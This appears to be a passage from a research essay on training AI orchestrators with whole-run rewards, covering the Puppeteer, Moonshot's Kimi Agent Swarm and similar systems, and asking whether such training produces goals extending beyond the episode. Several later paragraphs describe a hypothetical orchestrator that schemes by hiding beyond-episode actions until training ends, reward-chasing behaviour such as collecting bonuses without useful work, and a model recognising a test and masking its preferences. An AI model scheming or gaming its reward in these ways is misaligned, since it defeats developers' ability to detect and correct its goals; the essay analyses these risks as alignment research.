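Developers have begun to train coordinators on the results of whole runs, the situation that Christiano's ally said would undermine the reassuring picture. *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (Dang, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes an early example from the group behind ChatDev. The group trained a "puppeteer", a model that chooses which agent should act next based on the state of the task. The agents differ in their underlying models, tools and styles of reasoning, such as critiquing or breaking a problem into parts.

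The reward arrives when the task ends. It depends on *r*, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or a score between 0 and 1 for open-ended work such as writing software. Each step *t* also has a computing cost *C*ₜ. The value credited to the last step, *T*, is

*R*ₜ = *r* − *λC*ₜ, for *t* = *T*

and the value credited to each earlier step is

*R*ₜ = *γR*ₜ₊₁ − *λC*ₜ

In the experiments, *λ* was 0.1 and *γ*, which discounts later results, was 0.99. A run lasted about four steps. A correct answer at step four therefore adds 0.99³, or about 0.97, to the value of the first step, while anything that happens after the run ends adds nothing. In a long run, the discount can also make late results count for very little at the start. Over a thousand steps, the same *γ* would reduce the final answer's value at the first step to about 0.00004.

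With a pool of large models, training raised the system's average score on four kinds of task from 0.69 to 0.77. With small models, the average rose only from 0.627 to 0.632, and the score on ChatDev's own collection of software requests fell from 0.67 to 0.63. The puppeteer also learned to finish earlier when it had large models, because each extra step reduced its reward.

### Moonshot's Agent Swarm

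A much larger example is Agent Swarm, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI built into its model Kimi K2.5. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes an orchestrator that can create subagents, assign them tasks and combine what they find. Moonshot trains only the orchestrator, because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show how well each subagent did. The subagents run on fixed earlier versions of the model, and training treats their answers as part of the environment.

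The reward for a run has three parts:

reward = *λ*₁ × (starting subagents) + *λ*₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

The first part discourages the orchestrator from doing everything itself, which Moonshot calls serial collapse. Alone, it would encourage the orchestrator to start many subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewards finished subtasks. Moonshot lowers *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ to zero over the course of training, so that eventually the reward depends only on the quality of the result.

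The orchestrator also has to work within a limit on "critical steps". For each stage of a run, Moonshot adds the orchestrator's steps to those of the slowest subagent. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which then need 10, 12 and 40 steps. The stage counts as 41 critical steps. If the orchestrator had divided the same 62 steps of work into 20, 21 and 21, the stage would have counted as 22. The orchestrator can therefore get more done within the limit by dividing work evenly, and starting more subagents helps only if it reduces the number of steps the slowest one takes.

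The method worked well for searching. Schmid reports that the swarm scored 78.4% on BrowseComp, compared with 60.6% for a single agent.

An episode here is one task, and the orchestrator itself can take few steps in it. According to the announcement on Kimi's website, the orchestrator had at most 15 steps in the BrowseComp tests, and each subagent had at most 100. The next version, Kimi K2.6, can direct up to 300 subagents through 4,000 steps, but Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* still lists a limit of 15 steps for the orchestrator. These limits apply to use and testing, and the training runs may have differed. They suggest that Moonshot has so far increased the number of subagents its orchestrator directs much more than the number of steps the orchestrator takes.

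### Other trained coordinators

Later projects reward different things over a similar span. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) introduces ParaManager, which earns reward for a correct final answer, correctly formatted commands, parallel work with varied tools, and efficiency.

| Model | Job | What training rewards | Over what span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puppeteer | Chooses the next agent | Quality of the answer, minus computing cost | One task of about four steps |
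| Kimi K2.5 | Creates and directs subagents | Quality of the result, with two temporary bonuses | One task |
| ParaManager | Assigns subtasks to agents and tools | Correct answer, format, variety and efficiency | One task |
| Composer 2 | Writes code alone | Final outcome | One task, across several context windows |

*E³-Orch* (2026) describes an orchestrator that divides a task into milestones and revises them as the work proceeds. Training assigns credit for each milestone separately. This helps with long runs, where a single reward at the end gives little information about which decisions earned it. Finer credit makes longer runs practical to train on, so it could lead to longer episodes even though each piece of credit covers a shorter stretch.

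*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) surveyed 84 papers and systems and identified Kimi as the clearest public case of a company training its orchestrator. OpenAI and Anthropic had described how their coding products, Codex and Claude Code, run several agents, but had not disclosed whether they train models to coordinate those agents. The public examples may therefore be shorter and simpler than what the leading companies do. Zhang also found no method that explicitly trains an orchestrator to decide when to stop. The puppeteer learned to stop earlier only because its reward penalized each step.

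### Goals as long as the run, or longer?

This kind of training pushes the weights toward pursuing results, which an assembled agent's project does not do. But the direct pressure ends with the run. As with Carlsmith's gold coins, a short-term goal and a long-term one can earn the same reward. An orchestrator that wants the present market report to be good would earn the same reward as one that wants as many good reports as possible over the next ten years, as long as they make the same choices during the run.

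The two orchestrators would behave differently if the second spent part of its run on the future, for example by leaving instructions for later orchestrators. The extra steps would reduce its reward, so training would discourage them. But an orchestrator that understood it was in training could scheme by leaving no instructions until training was over, and training couldn't distinguish it from the harmless one. So rewarding whole runs doesn't favor a beyond-episode goal, but it can't rule out a well-hidden one.

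Training clearly produces behavior that follows the reward. Moonshot needed a bonus for finished subtasks because an orchestrator with a bonus only for starting subagents could collect that bonus without dividing the work usefully. This fits Christiano's expectation that models will come to want reward or something close to it, although the behavior alone can't show that a model wants anything. A coordinator that cared only about its reward for the current run would be unreliable and might cheat, but it would have no reason to sacrifice that reward to gain power later.

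The pressure could extend to longer periods as customers ask for coordinators that manage projects for months. The most direct way to train such coordinators is on longer runs, but this is slow. If training requires a thousand updates, each based on the results of the last, it takes about six weeks with one-hour runs and 83 years with month-long runs. Running many copies at once gives more data per update but does not shorten each run. Developers can overlap the runs, but the model then learns from the actions of an outdated version of itself.

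That leaves them with Carlsmith's other method, rewarding a short planning session for the good it seems likely to do months later. None of the trained coordinators described here is trained that way. Composer 2 comes slightly closer, because Cursor also trains it on users' responses, such as whether they ask for further changes. Those responses are actual consequences, so they extend the episode beyond the coding session. They also give the model an incentive to influence how satisfied users feel. A grader that predicted the state of a project in a year would not be limited to the period in which users respond. Training a coordinator with such a grader would be the clearest case of developers giving it goals beyond its episode.

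Researchers could test directly for such goals by training copies of one orchestrator on runs of ten minutes, an hour and a day. They could then give each copy a task in which it could do slightly worse in exchange for something useful only after the run, such as a larger budget for later orchestrators. The instructions would ask only for the present task. If the copies trained on longer runs made the trade more often, that would support Carlsmith's suspicion about long episodes. If no copy made it, the result would be less informative, because a model that recognized the test would also refuse the trade.
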